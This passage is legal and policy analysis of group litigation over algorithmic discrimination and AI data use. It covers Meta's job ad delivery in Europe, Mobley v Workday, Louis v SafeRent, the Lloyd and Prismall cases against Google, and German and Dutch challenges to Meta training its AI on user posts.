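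The complainants again relied on Global Witness's tests. French law, like Dutch law, requires the company to justify itself once the facts suggest discrimination. The Défenseur concluded that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination. Floriane Volt of Fondation des Femmes said the system kept women out of traditionally male sectors, where pay and career prospects tend to be better.

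The Défenseur recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory, and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta responded, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*.

The Défenseur's decisions are not binding, so Meta was free to disagree. According to the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), when somebody ignores a recommendation, the institution can issue a formal demand with a deadline and, if that fails, publish a special report in France's official gazette that names the company. This could be a serious threat to a small employer, but Meta has had bad publicity about its advertising for years and may not worry much about one more report. The Défenseur's power to obtain information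 from private companies, which the complainants lacked, may be more useful.

### What the American settlements changed

Legal action in the United States had already changed Facebook's advertising in two stages. In March 2019 Facebook settled five lawsuits with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others. The plaintiffs objected that Facebook let advertisers choose which groups would see advertisements for housing, jobs or credit. The ACLU's *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes* compares the practice to job advertisements explicitly for men or women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code.

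The 2019 settlement did not fix Facebook's delivery system, which still split the audience by gender when Global Witness later ran advertisements that were not targeted by gender. The Justice Department challenged ad delivery in a case about housing advertisements. Meta settled that case in 2022 by agreeing to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, under court oversight.

The new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the eligible audience. If men make up half the eligible audience but 70% of those who have seen the advertisement, the gap is 20 percentage points. The system then changes the bidding to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women. Meta designed it not to rely explicitly on a user's gender or race when setting a bid, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if the system works, the result is the same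 as if it had explicitly relied on them.

In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Meta reported that it was using the system for American housing advertisements, by gender and estimated race, and was preparing to extend it to jobs and credit. Outside researchers later tested the system by running 36 pairs of advertisements with and without it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system generally narrowed the gaps on the settlement's measure. But for gender, the gap was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system. An advertisement whose audience would otherwise be 96% male would be a much harder test.

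The researchers also found that the correction raises the cost of each advertisement, so a given budget reaches fewer people. Suppose an employer has €100, and a thousand showings cost €5 for men and €10 for women. Spending everything on men buys 20,000 showings. An equal split buys about 6,700 for each sex, or 13,300 in total, which is a third fewer. Most people who object to the original split would probably accept the smaller audience, though Meta could limit the reduction by charging less for such advertisements.

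### No visible change in Europe

Meta does not appear to have announced any change to how it delivers job advertisements in Europe since the two rulings. The French deadline passed in January 2026, and no formal demand or special report seems to have been made public since. Bannor discussed the case with Anadolu Agency in October 2026, and the resulting article mentioned no correction by Meta.

Meta has pointed to its limits on targeting, which now cover more than 40 European countries and territories. But it introduced them before either ruling, and they restrict what the advertiser may choose, so they would have made no difference to Global Witness's advertisements. The relevant changes are those Meta made to ad delivery in the United States. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told Dotto it was "outrageous" that the company had not applied them everywhere. Meta would need to adapt the American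 system to European law, but it can no longer argue that correcting an advertisement's audience is technically impossible.

Anyone can check whether Meta has quietly fixed the problem by buying the same advertisements again, and the new results would also be useful in court. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* says that the Dutch complainants were considering their next steps and willing to work with Meta on a fairer system. Bureau Clara Wichmann could seek a binding order under the Dutch law that the SyRI coalition used, with the Institute's ruling as part of its evidence.

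### Systems that outsiders cannot buy into

The campaigners could test Facebook by buying advertisements because it sells them to almost anybody and gives buyers a breakdown of the audience. The breakdown covered only gender and age, so the campaigners could not check whether ethnicity and religion also affect who sees a job advertisement, as Bannor suspects. Meta could make future tests harder by giving advertisers less information.

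The public has no comparable access to hiring software, because its customers are employers. A campaign group could submit fake applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity, but it might need hundreds for each sex or ethnicity to detect a modest gap. The applications would also waste recruiters' time and could break the website's rules. Inventing benefit claims to test a welfare score would be worse, since that could be fraud. Chatbots are much easier to test because anyone can talk to them, but testers see only their own conversations and can't count how often the chatbot gave other people a particular answer.

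Another approach is to analyse real customers' advertisements. In 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an American drivers' organisation, filed a discrimination charge against Meta with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Its lawyers, Gupta Wessler, say the 44-page charge used Meta's own data about numerous job advertisements that employers had published. The organisation did not have to buy advertisements itself, and nobody could accuse it of choosing unrealistic vacancies. But this method works only if the company makes enough data available.

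Global Witness wants governments to make companies assess whether their algorithms discriminate and publish the results. It also wants an independent regulator to be able to carry out its own audits. Without a duty to assess and publish, a group that suspects a recruitment tool of discrimination may have to sue first and hope a judge orders the company to hand over its records.

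## Automated job screening: Mobley v Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications, in a federal court in California. He asked to represent other applicants who were African American, over 40 or disabled. Private lawyers represented him and no campaign group backed the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. His lawsuit is the leading American group case over hiring software, but after nearly four years no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

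### A hundred rejections

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in IT support and customer service. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his allegations. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, allegedly had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

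His CV listed Morehouse and a graduation year of 1995, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age without asking about either. Many employers also had him take a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he says people with depression are likely to do worse on these.

Mobley's hundred rejections are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. With the pass rates from the earlier screening example, 12% and 8%, they multiply the odds of bias by about 85. But that assumes one of those rates is correct, and a hundred rejections in a row would be very unlikely at either. The chance is about three in a million at 12% and one in 4,200 at 8%. If employers interview just 2% of applicants for such jobs, the chance is 13% even without discrimination. The results were also not independent, because any weakness in his CV would have counted against him each time.

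The email Mobley received in the middle of the night suggests that a computer rejected him, but it doesn't show why. An employer's own rule, such as rejecting anyone without a particular licence, could have produced an email just as quickly. See and Tyman (2024) point out in *Mobley v. Workday* that disclosure is still needed to test whether the timing meant what Mobley thought it did. He had never seen a score and knew nothing about how the software treated other people.

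Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not identify a specific practice that caused a disparity. He filed a new complaint with more detail about his applications, and she ruled on it in July. American judges assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true. She decided that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data, made it plausible that the software had rejected him for reasons other than his qualifications. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim of *disparate impact*, the American term for indirect discrimination, to proceed.

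### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Federal employment discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that as a software vendor it was neither. Judge Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. However, the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged this, partly because Workday advertised on its website that its software could automatically advance or reject candidates.

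At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked Workday's lawyers to imagine that a vendor's tool secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and that the employers using it did not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could accuse an employer of intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Judge Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be.

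She also refused to treat software differently from a person doing the same job. In 1982, an appeals court held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave women smaller payments. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

A vendor whose product only carries out the employer's instructions is not an agent. A spreadsheet company, for example, would not be liable if an employer sorted applicants by age and ignored the older ones. Workday's liability therefore depends on how much its software contributes to the decision beyond what each employer has asked for, and Workday and its customers hold most of the evidence about that. Judge Lin has ruled only that Mobley may try to prove that Workday was an agent.

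### A collective of applicants over forty

In February 2025 Mobley asked the court to turn the age claim into an opt-in collective action. By then four more applicants over forty had joined him, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost as many rejections. Judge Lin granted the request on 16 May in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

Members of a collective must be "similarly situated", and judges in California usually check this twice. At the first check, the plaintiffs must make substantial allegations, with some support from sworn statements or documents, that a single decision, policy or plan harmed them all. If they pass, the court only approves a notice inviting others to join. After disclosure, the defendant can ask the judge to look at the evidence and *decertify* the collective, which would leave each person to sue alone. Workday wanted a stricter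 first check because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. Judge Lin refused, partly because a company could then benefit from holding back important documents until after her ruling.

Workday argued that it does not recommend candidates, so nobody could have been "denied employment recommendations", as Mobley's definition required. But its Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin thought a person graded "low" could well have been denied a recommendation.

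Workday argued more broadly that employers and applicants differ too much for one case. Employers choose whether to turn on the AI features, and a feature that learns from a company's existing staff may behave differently at each company. It also pointed out that some plaintiffs had lacked the minimum qualifications for certain jobs, left clues to their age off their applications, or received interviews and offers. Judge Lin answered that the collective included only people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and that whether the AI puts people over forty at a disadvantage has the same answer for all of them. Company-wide statistics can prove a net effect even if some employers show none. Workday could still try to show at the second check that its system did not work uniformly.

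Her view of the injury also helps with a problem from the screening example, in which nobody could tell which forty of the 920 rejected applicants had lost a place. She held that applicants who want an order to stop the practice need to show only that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply again. Their qualifications do not matter for that purpose. Which applicants lost a place would still matter for damages, which she suggested the court could consider person by person later.

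Workday also objected to the size of the group. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software since September 2020, and that a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. The 1.1 billion figure counts applications rather than people, and Mobley alone submitted over a hundred. It also includes applications from people under forty and applications to employers that never turned on the AI features. Judge Lin called the figure a rough estimate and said that, in any case, a company could not avoid notice because it was accused of harming many people.

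### Finding people who could join

Applicants do not see their grades and cannot tell whether an employer had turned the feature on. Publishing a list of the employers that had would have solved this, but in the court's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) Judge Lin accepted that revealing even Workday's general customer list could harm the company. Applicants therefore had to list from memory every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020.

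Two days later, in the court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025), she set out the next steps. An outside administrator would compare each person's list with Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features. Anyone with a match could join, and the lawyers would then ask the employers what the software had reported about that person. Employers would learn the names of those who joined, which may have deterred people who were still looking for work. The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and spread it through social media rather than on Workday's platform, where the applicants were.

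The two sides also disagreed about which products the case covered. Workday had bought HiredScore in 2024. HiredScore's Spotlight feature rates applications, and its Fetch feature finds past applicants for new vacancies. Workday said their algorithms differed from Candidate Skills Match. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that Judge Lin left that issue for the decertification stage and told Workday to identify the customers using HiredScore as well. She allowed it to leave out customers it could "determine definitively" had received no scores or rankings.

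The deadline for joining the lawsuit was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined. Nobody knows how many could have joined, but if the number were ten million, 15,000 would be 0.15% of them.

An opt-out class action would automatically include the rest. The plaintiffs were seeking one by September 2026, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. Their proposed classes cover race, sex, disability and age. The federal age law allows only the opt-in procedure, so the age class probably relies on California law, which Judge Lin allowed the plaintiffs to use in June. She accepted that Workday's headquarters connected the case closely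 enough to the state, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Certifying a class requires much more evidence than the first check on the collective did.

### What disclosure has produced

Workday's own bias tests might have been the most useful evidence, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disclosure disputes in the case, ruled that the company could keep them secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege. Maatman and his co-authors therefore advise companies to put lawyers in charge of such tests, which lets a vendor tell the public that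 it tests for bias while withholding the results from a court.

The privilege would matter less if the plaintiffs could run their own test. They would need to know who applied to each employer, how old the applicants were, how the software graded them and what happened to their applications. Workday stores applicants' data, but its contracts forbid it to look at confidential personal data except in certain cases, such as under a court order. In 2025 Judge Lin thought Workday could probably use that exception to find people to notify. A year later, Judge Beeler ruled that the exception did not give Workday legal control of the data, because Workday had no right to obtain it from its customers on demand. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work out a solution together.

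The plaintiffs won access to the workforce reports that Workday files with the government about its own staff, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. The reports may show whether Workday had reason to suspect a problem. But they cover only one employer, and data on its staff cannot show which applicants the software rated lower.

Some of the delay was the fault of the plaintiffs' lawyers. They received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had not sent any employer a demand for evidence by mid-January. In the court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They seemed not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents until months after receiving them. She questioned whether they could adequately represent the class, whose members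 had not chosen them. The lawyers disputed the criticism and said that the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large American organisation for older people, was in "serious discussions" about joining them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). The case had been running for almost three years before an organisation of the kind that brought the European cases considered joining it.

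### The position in December 2026

On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the proposed classes and asked Judge Lin to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny summarises both filings. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections, and did not analyse age because the data that Workday and others had handed over did not include it.

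This is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, because Judge Lin has already said they must show at this stage that the software did not recommend them. They can fairly reply that Workday's customers hold the missing evidence. Missing ages also need not defeat their case, since in 2025 she expected that graduation years could often be used instead.

Another of Workday's arguments is much weaker. The plaintiffs' sworn statements describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not, and both groups rejected or ignored the applicants. But employers reject or ignore most applicants with or without AI, and these statements, like most complaints, come from people who lost out. If Workday's count is right, though, four-fifths of these employers had not turned on any of the features that the plaintiffs blame, which suggests that applicants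 are poor judges of where the software was in use.

Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools disadvantage older, Black or disabled people, or that they had any part in rejecting Mobley. Workday has confirmed in its answers that Candidate Skills Match grades applicants and reports the grades to employers that turn it on. The plaintiffs' other claims about the software are still unproven, and so is much of Workday's account of how little influence it has.

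The plaintiffs' main victories have been on points of law, and a higher court could reverse them. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 Judge Lin held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought her order changed little. The lawsuit did continue as before, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under this law. If the appeals court for California agrees with them, the federal age claim will fail whatever the software does. In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question early. She will hear arguments on the classes and the collective on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued.

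### The tenant score in Louis v SafeRent

A similar case about housing took two and a half years. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a tenant's rent. SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324, below the 443 that the landlord's management company required. She and another renter brought a class action in 2022. They argued that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, did not account for the voucher, and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

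Like Workday, SafeRent argued that it did not make the decisions, but in 2023 the judge allowed the central housing discrimination claim against it to proceed. In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, in which SafeRent admitted no liability. The company agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had first validated the score.

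The renters had some advantages over Mobley. Louis knew that a program had scored her and what her score was, and the same company had given everyone in her class the same kind of score. Mobley has to establish, employer by employer, whether the software scored anyone.

### Settlements, lawyers' fees and arbitration

Critics of group litigation object that companies often settle before anybody has proved anything. The SafeRent settlement left open whether the score was discriminatory, so it gives tenants challenging another company's score no finding to rely on. Even so, it removed the score for the people who had complained, which a judgment for damages might not have done. Mobley's lawyers have pursued their claims for longer and have not yet changed Workday's software. A settlement that also required the company to publish its test results would address much of the objection, though a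 company that has fought to keep them secret would want something in return.

Another complaint is that lawyers' fees and costs took about $1.1 million of the SafeRent settlement, nearly half. That looks bad if the purpose was compensation, but less so if it was to change the score, which benefits every applicant with a voucher at no cost to them. American civil rights laws let successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees from the defendant because few people could otherwise afford to bring such claims. The lawyers earn nothing if they lose, so a small firm may take on a case that is too big for it, which may explain the missed deadlines in Mobley's case.

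Arbitration clauses can prevent a group case from starting, because they require a person to take any dispute to a private arbitrator, usually alone. In 2018 the US Supreme Court upheld clauses that stop employees from bringing claims together, and an employer could put one in its application form. Mobley's case has survived so far, and suing the vendor may have helped, because an applicant's agreement with an employer does not automatically cover the company that made the software. But American courts sometimes let an agent rely on an arbitration clause that its principal signed, so the ruling that a vendor can be an employer's agent could help vendors send applicants' claims to arbitration.

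The Supreme Court held in 2002 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal employment discrimination laws, can sue even when the worker has agreed to arbitrate. The Commission supported Mobley's argument about vendors in 2024, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency had never brought a case over an employer's use of AI. It is unlikely to bring one like Mobley's now. His remaining federal discrimination claims all rely on disparate impact, and Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using that theory.

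## Claims over personal data given to AI developers: DeepMind and Meta

Mobley has spent years trying to establish what Workday's software did. The facts should be easier to establish in a claim about the data an AI developer collects, because the company has often announced its plans or does not dispute what happened. In 2015 a London hospital trust gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2025 Meta told Facebook and Instagram users that it would train AI on their public posts. Organisations and individuals sued on behalf of the people concerned, and so far they have lost. British judges thought the patients had too little in common, so they never decided whether DeepMind had done anything wrong. German judges examined Meta's plan and provisionally found it lawful.

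### Four million iPhone users

In England and Wales, Parliament has created a class action only for competition law. But an older procedure lets one person sue on behalf of everyone with the "same interest" in a claim, without requiring them to sign up. Richard Lloyd, with money from a commercial litigation funder, tried to use this procedure against Google. He alleged that Google had secretly tracked about 4 million iPhone users for several months in 2011 and 2012 so that advertisers could target them.

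Lloyd could not investigate how the tracking had affected each of them, so he sought the same amount for everybody. At the suggested £750 each, Google would have owed about £3 billion. He argued that people lose something of value when they lose control of their data, whether or not they notice.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in November 2021. Its press summary, *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021), gives two reasons. First, the Data Protection Act 1998 offered compensation for "damage", which the court took to mean financial loss or distress caused by the breach, not the breach itself. Second, each user had to prove what Google had unlawfully done with her own data, since someone who hardly used her phone's browser might have had no grounds for complaint.

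The judges did not object to the procedure itself, and thought that digital technology had made it more useful. Lloyd could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law and left individuals to claim compensation afterwards. He had not proposed this, "doubtless" because it would not have paid. No commercial funder would want to back such a claim, because the first stage would bring in no money and in the second each user would have to prove a loss that might be smaller than the cost of proving it.

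### The DeepMind patients

The Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust transferred its patients' records to DeepMind in October 2015 for the development of Streams, an app that helps clinicians spot acute kidney injury. Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued under data protection law in September 2021 and dropped the claim after *Lloyd*. In April 2022 he sued again, this time for the tort of misuse of private information, according to the High Court's judgment in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023). This avoided the Data Protection Act's definition of damage but required him to show that patients had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

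He too asked for compensation only for loss of control, based on the least harm that any patient had suffered. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, explains why this failed. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. All 1.6 million patients had to have the same interest, and every one of their claims needed a realistic prospect of success.
2. The hospital had sent DeepMind a great deal about some patients and very little about others, such as people who left the emergency department before anyone saw them. To make the claims alike, Prismall's lawyers left out whatever varied, including distress.
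3. The judge then imagined the weakest claimant who still belonged to the group. This patient had attended once, the record contained nothing particularly sensitive, the transfer had not upset her, and she had already put the same information on social media.
4. That patient had no realistic prospect of showing that she could expect privacy or that the intrusion was more than trivial. Even if she succeeded, she would get only nominal damages.
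5. Because her claim would fail, the patients did not all have the same interest, and the judge struck out the whole action. If the lawyers had put the more sensitive records back in, the claims would have differed again.

We can write the problem as a formula. If patient *i* could win an amount *v*ᵢ by suing alone, then

value of separate claims = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

value of the representative claim = *n* × (the smallest *v*)

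Suppose 160,000 patients had claims worth £2,000, another 960,000 had claims worth £200, and the remaining 480,000 had no claim. The claims would be worth £512 million if brought separately but nothing if brought together, because each of the 1.6 million patients would be assigned the minimum value, which is zero. The result would be the same if only 160 patients, one in 10,000, had no claim. Adding patients can lower that minimum but never raise it, whereas adding applicants in the job-screening example made the evidence stronger.

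This treats the other patients harshly. The judge did not have to find out how many patients were like the imagined one, and there may have been very few whose social media posts contained everything in their hospital records. Prismall said he had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, so he had to argue a weaker case than his own. His lawyers accepted that any patient who wanted more than the minimum would have to leave the group and sue separately.

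A narrower group might have helped, but it would be hard to define. A lawyer could use the hospital's files to limit it to patients with several admissions, for example, but the files do not show which patients have written about their illness online. Prismall's lawyers offered no new definition in the High Court, and the amendments they proposed on appeal did not solve the social media problem.

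The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Prismall -v- Google UK Limited and another* (2024) on 11 December 2024. The judges said that a representative claim for misuse of private information was "always going to be very difficult to bring". *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025), by barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, concluded that the ruling probably ends such claims altogether.

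Better disclosure would not have saved the claim, because Google and DeepMind filed witness statements that described the transfer in far more detail than Prismall had when he sued, and the two sides agreed on much of it.

### Why Britain still requires a mandate

A charity could not have led either case in its own name, because the person who sues must share the group's interest and a charity has no medical records. But Britain kept Article 80 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so ministers could still let charities act without a mandate under Article 80(2). They asked for views in 2020, received 345 written responses, and decided against it in February 2021.

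The UK Government (2021) reasoned that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could already investigate failings across whole industries, and it saw too little evidence that the existing system was failing. It also worried about uncertainty for businesses and extra work for the ICO and the courts. Business groups had warned of an American-style compensation culture in which lawyers and funders took most of the money.

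The first reason has some support. The ICO had investigated the police's use of live facial recognition and a police database of suspected gang members after charities raised concerns, although no individual had authorised them to complain. But privacy groups pointed to their complaint about online advertising auctions, which the ICO had not resolved. The ICO broadly supported the purpose of Article 80(2), because people may not know that anyone has misused their data. Open Rights Group had earlier made a similar argument in its *Complete DCMS response on GDPR derogations*, that an average person could hardly find out which organisations held data about her.

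The government also cited *Lloyd*, which the Court of Appeal had allowed to proceed, as a sign that a form of collective action was already possible. The Supreme Court threw out Lloyd's claim less than nine months later. That undermined this argument for leaving the law alone, and *Prismall* has weakened it further.

Competition law may offer a way round. *Prismall v Google*, by the claimant law firm Hausfeld, argues that Parliament should extend the more flexible competition class action to data protection. Some claimants have instead tried to bring their data claims under competition law. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that Meta lost an appeal to stop millions of Facebook users from seeking "user damages", meaning money for the use of their personal data. The users must still prove a breach of competition law, and most misuse of data does not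 breach it.

### How Meta came to postpone its training

In June 2024 Meta told European users that from the 26th it would use what they posted to develop AI. Users could object, but Meta would not ask for their consent. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, said it had complained to data protection authorities in 11 EU countries and asked them to use an urgent procedure. The group objected that Meta's new privacy policy covered private as well as public data. Meta replied that it would use only public content.

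The Irish authority, which supervises Meta for the EU, then asked the company to wait, and Meta postponed the training. Noyb's complaints probably contributed, but the German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW (VZ NRW) had also sent Meta a formal warning, and the Irish authority had its own concerns. Meta changed its plans within weeks, before any court had considered them.

The delay lasted 11 months. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on AI models. The Board replied in December 2024 that developers could in principle train on personal data without consent. Meta then revised its plan, adding measures to remove identifying details and a better objection form. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May.

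### The Cologne ruling

VZ NRW asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim injunction on 12 May 2025. It had standing, according to the judgment (15 UKl 2/25), which it has published. Nobody had to calculate a loss, so the problem that defeated Prismall did not arise. The judges refused the injunction on 23 May because, on a preliminary examination, they thought Meta's training was lawful.

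Meta relied on *legitimate interest*, one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. This ground does not require consent, but the company must meet three conditions.

First, the interest must be legitimate, real and clearly described. Meta wanted to build a conversational assistant suited to regional customs, and the judges held that such a commercial aim was enough.

The company must also need the data. VZ NRW suggested that Meta could train on anonymised or artificial data, or only on people's exchanges with its AI. It argued that Meta should have to justify using each piece of information. The judges did not believe the alternatives would work as well, and they refused to set requirements that would make large-scale training impossible.

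Finally, the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. The judges noted that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta would remove details such as names and telephone numbers, and that users had about six weeks to object or make their posts private. They acknowledged that a model may memorise personal data and that Meta could not easily delete it afterwards. They also found that users could not have expected this use of anything they posted before 26 June 2024, but considered it sufficient that those users could object.

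People who appear in somebody else's posts cannot object to the use of those posts. For example, a mother can object to the use of her own account, but not to the use of a photograph of her child on a school's page. The judges recognised this and still decided for Meta, partly because a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail that appears only once in a huge dataset.

The Cologne judges had more difficulty with sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality. The GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that one sensitive item can be enough to bring a whole dataset under the ban. The Cologne judges were certain that Meta's dataset would contain sensitive data. They held that users who publish facts about their own health have chosen to make them public. For facts about other people, they held that the ban takes effect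 only when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that the judges were not entirely sure about this. They said they might refer the question to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

VZ NRW's remaining argument concerned the Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from separate services without consent. Meta planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into one dataset. The judges held that "combining" means linking data about the same person, which Meta did not intend to do.

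### What the critics say

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the decision convincing. In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025), who teaches data protection and AI law, calls it a judicial failure. Pesch argues that the GDPR does not allow a company to use sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest, and that nobody yet understood the risks of large models well enough to be as confident as the judges were.

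The rule that a person must ask before the ban protects her seems to be the weakest part of the judgment. The judges took it from a case about search engines, where it makes sense because people can search their own names and see what comes up. But a person cannot search Meta's training data, so if a neighbour has mentioned her illness in a public post, she may never learn of it and so never ask.

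Pesch also criticises the evidence. Meta relied on statements by one of its product managers, which the judges treated as formal affirmations, with criminal penalties for lying. Two people who attended the hearing, one of them on VZ NRW's side, told Pesch that the statements did not meet the formal requirements. The judgment does not mention Llama, the model Meta was training, although what a model will do affects how much harm it might cause. In the SyRI case, the Dutch State lost because it would not let the judges see how its system worked. Meta only had to persuade the Cologne judges that its account was more likely right than wrong, the normal standard in urgent German proceedings.

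According to the same two people, the judges said during the six-hour hearing that Meta's plan would clearly break the Digital Markets Act, but ruled the opposite the next day. Pesch suspects the judges were under pressure not to obstruct European AI. There is no direct evidence of this, and Pesch accepts that judges may change their minds after a hearing. The night before, the Irish authority had published a statement in which it raised no objection to the training if Meta took certain measures. Pesch thinks the judges gave too much weight to this one-page statement, which cited no provision of the GDPR.

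Pesch's sources also say that the judges suggested a delay of two or three months, which Meta refused. Meta had already waited 11 months, so a slightly longer wait would probably have done it limited harm, whereas personal data is hard to remove from a trained model. noyb points out that Meta also lets anyone download Llama, so it could hardly recall an unlawful version. This was a good reason to order a short delay even if the judges thought Meta would probably win.

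Noyb proposes that Meta ask users for consent. It argues that if 10% agreed, Meta would have enough text for its AI to learn Europe's languages. That may be true of widely spoken languages, but Noyb offers no test of the claim, and the users who agreed might not write like everyone else.

Regulators did not stop the training either. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had started an urgent procedure to stop Meta training on Germans' data for at least three months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025). He dropped it on 27 May for the sake of a consistent European position, and Meta began training the same day. The interim ruling was final, according to the German news report *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, and VZ NRW said it would consider full proceedings.

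### Later cases in Germany and the Netherlands

SOMI, a Dutch foundation that campaigns on data and consumer rights, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025 to stop the training, which had already begun. It lost on 12 August because the judges thought it had waited too long. Meta had announced its plan 74 days before SOMI applied. SOMI replied that Meta's description of the data it would use had kept changing. An organisation in this position may not know enough to sue when the company announces its plan, and by the time it knows enough, it may be too late.

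SOMI lost its case in Schleswig on timing, and the judges did not decide that the training was lawful. PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections* reports that they found the training would inevitably include information about children, because adults post about them. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025) reports SOMI's claim that the ruling showed Meta had broken the GDPR, which goes further than the judges' finding.

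In February 2026 SOMI began a collective action in Germany for damages over both the training of Meta's chatbot and what SOMI calls its addictive design (MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026)). Two months later the Berlin Court of Appeal dismissed a comparable claim against the social network X. German law lets an organisation combine consumers' claims only if they are "similar". Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026) explains that the judges did not think claims for non-material damage, such as distress or loss of control, met this test. Their reasoning is close to that in *Prismall*. If Germany's Federal Court of Justice upholds the ruling, SOMI's claim for damages against Meta will also be at risk.

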